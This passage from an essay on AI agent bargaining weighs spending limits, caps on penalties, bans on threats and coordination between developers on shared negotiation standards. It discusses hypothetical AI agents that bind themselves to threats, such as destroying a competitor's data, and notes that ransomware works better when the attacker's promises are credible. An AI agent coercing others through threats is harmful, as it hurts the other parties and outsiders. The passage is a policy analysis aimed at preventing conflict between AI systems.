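A company can also limit the damage by restricting how much its agent may commit. An agent with a $10,000 spending limit cannot lose $1 million through a bug or a bad bargain. But a spending limit is also a commitment, so it can cause bargains to fail. In the house sale, a buyer's agent with a limit of $17,000 and a seller's agent with a minimum of $18,000 would never agree, even though their owners could gain $4,000 between them. The owners could complete the sale by allowing exceptions, but then no one would believe either limit in the next negotiation.

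A regulator could instead limit the penalty an agent can attach to its own concessions. In the demand game, if deposits were capped at 30, an agent that had claimed 60 would still have a reason to give in when the other side held firm. The same cap would weaken promises, because an agent that could gain more than 30 by breaking its word would have a reason to do so.

### Why it is hard to ban only threats

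Schelling's definition of a threat suggests a narrower rule. It would forbid an agent from binding itself to harm someone when its only reason for the harm would be to extract a concession. This would cover a program that destroys a competitor's data unless the competitor leaves the market.

The rule would miss the fast seller in Brown and MacKay's model, who punishes a rival with price cuts that are profitable in themselves. Others could give themselves a reason to carry out their threats. For example, someone who threatens to damage a company could first bet on its share price falling, then present the threat as a warning about a profitable plan.

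A ban could also prohibit useful penalties. For example, a contract might destroy a party's deposit if that party breaks a promise. Destroying the deposit is pure waste, but the threat of losing it makes the promise believable. Lawmakers could exempt penalties that the party at risk has accepted. They would then have to make sure that the party was not coerced, which is harder to judge from code than whether it signed.

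Allowing promises while banning threats would not separate good uses from bad ones either. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. Making every conditional commitment unenforceable would also block the readable pledges that let two charitable funds cooperate.

A better test might be whether the target ends up worse off than if the two parties had never met. A ransomware victim is worse off even after paying and recovering its files, whereas each charitable fund gains from the other's pledge. But this test would miss harm to outsiders. In Brown and MacKay's model, the slower seller earns slightly more than under ordinary competition, while customers pay much higher prices. Antitrust rules would have to address that harm separately.

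### Who should set the rules

Two sensible agents built by different developers could still fail to agree. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this to cultural differences in the ultimatum game. Average offers from students at Western universities were usually 42–48%, while average offers across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI agents trained separately may also learn different standards for an acceptable offer.

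Torges argues against leaving this problem to later, more capable systems, because they would first have to agree on a bargaining rule. Each rule favors one side, so choosing one is another bargain that could fail. Training may also have fixed the systems' preferences by then.

Agreeing on rules is easier for today's developers because they know less about which rule would favor them. Suppose two developers can adopt either of two standards. One would give the first developer's system 60 and the second's 40, and the other would reverse the shares. If they can't agree, both get nothing. Developers who know which standard favors them each have 20 at stake. If each is only 60% sure, its preferred standard is worth 52 on average and the other 48, so only 4 is at stake. If they have no idea, both standards are worth 50 to each developer, so they can choose either.

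Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a slightly larger share, which should also make agreement easier. But neither advantage guarantees agreement, because developers in a close race may settle on incompatible designs before seeing each other's, and they may not realize that they need to coordinate. Their ignorance will also shrink as they learn how their agents perform.

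Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, people may not have long to coordinate their design choices, as Torges wants, before AI systems make many of those choices. The signatories asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of this research. Their statement shows that people across the industry can make a joint appeal, but agreeing on how their products should bargain is much harder.

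Torges considers two kinds of agreement between developers. They could build one joint system, which would remove the need for bargaining between their systems, but combining separate organizations is difficult. Or they could keep separate systems and train them to be compatible, for example by using the same instructions for high-stakes negotiations. Torges expects the second option to be easier and largely self-enforcing, since a developer that abandoned the shared standard would risk failed bargains for its own system too. An agreement between competitors might still raise antitrust problems.

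Shared tests could help even developers who hadn't noticed the problem. Torges suggests holding tournaments between different laboratories' systems, or requiring each new system to be tested against existing ones in isolation. Later developers would then have to adapt to earlier systems. But each developer would want to release first to set the standard, so developers could end up racing to deploy their systems instead of racing to commit.

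A developer could also act alone by building an agent that accepts every proposed agreement. Such an agent would avoid conflict, but other agents could take almost everything from it, so Torges doubts that developers would find this acceptable. If the agent refuses even some offers, bargaining can still fail.

National rules could have a milder version of this weakness. If only one country imposed the ten-minute delay, foreign agents that could bind themselves instantly would have an advantage over that country's companies. The country could avoid this by applying the delay only when both agents are subject to it, but its agents would then have to verify which rules their counterparts follow. A ban on making threats would put a country that adopted it alone at less of a disadvantage, as long as its agents could still commit to refusing threats.

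Rules may be easiest to introduce in the marketplaces where agents meet, because an operator can apply the same delay, expiry date and clash check to everyone who trades there. No agent in the marketplace would then be restrained while its counterpart was not. But agents could still negotiate elsewhere to use threats, and a marketplace operator has no authority over two governments in a crisis.
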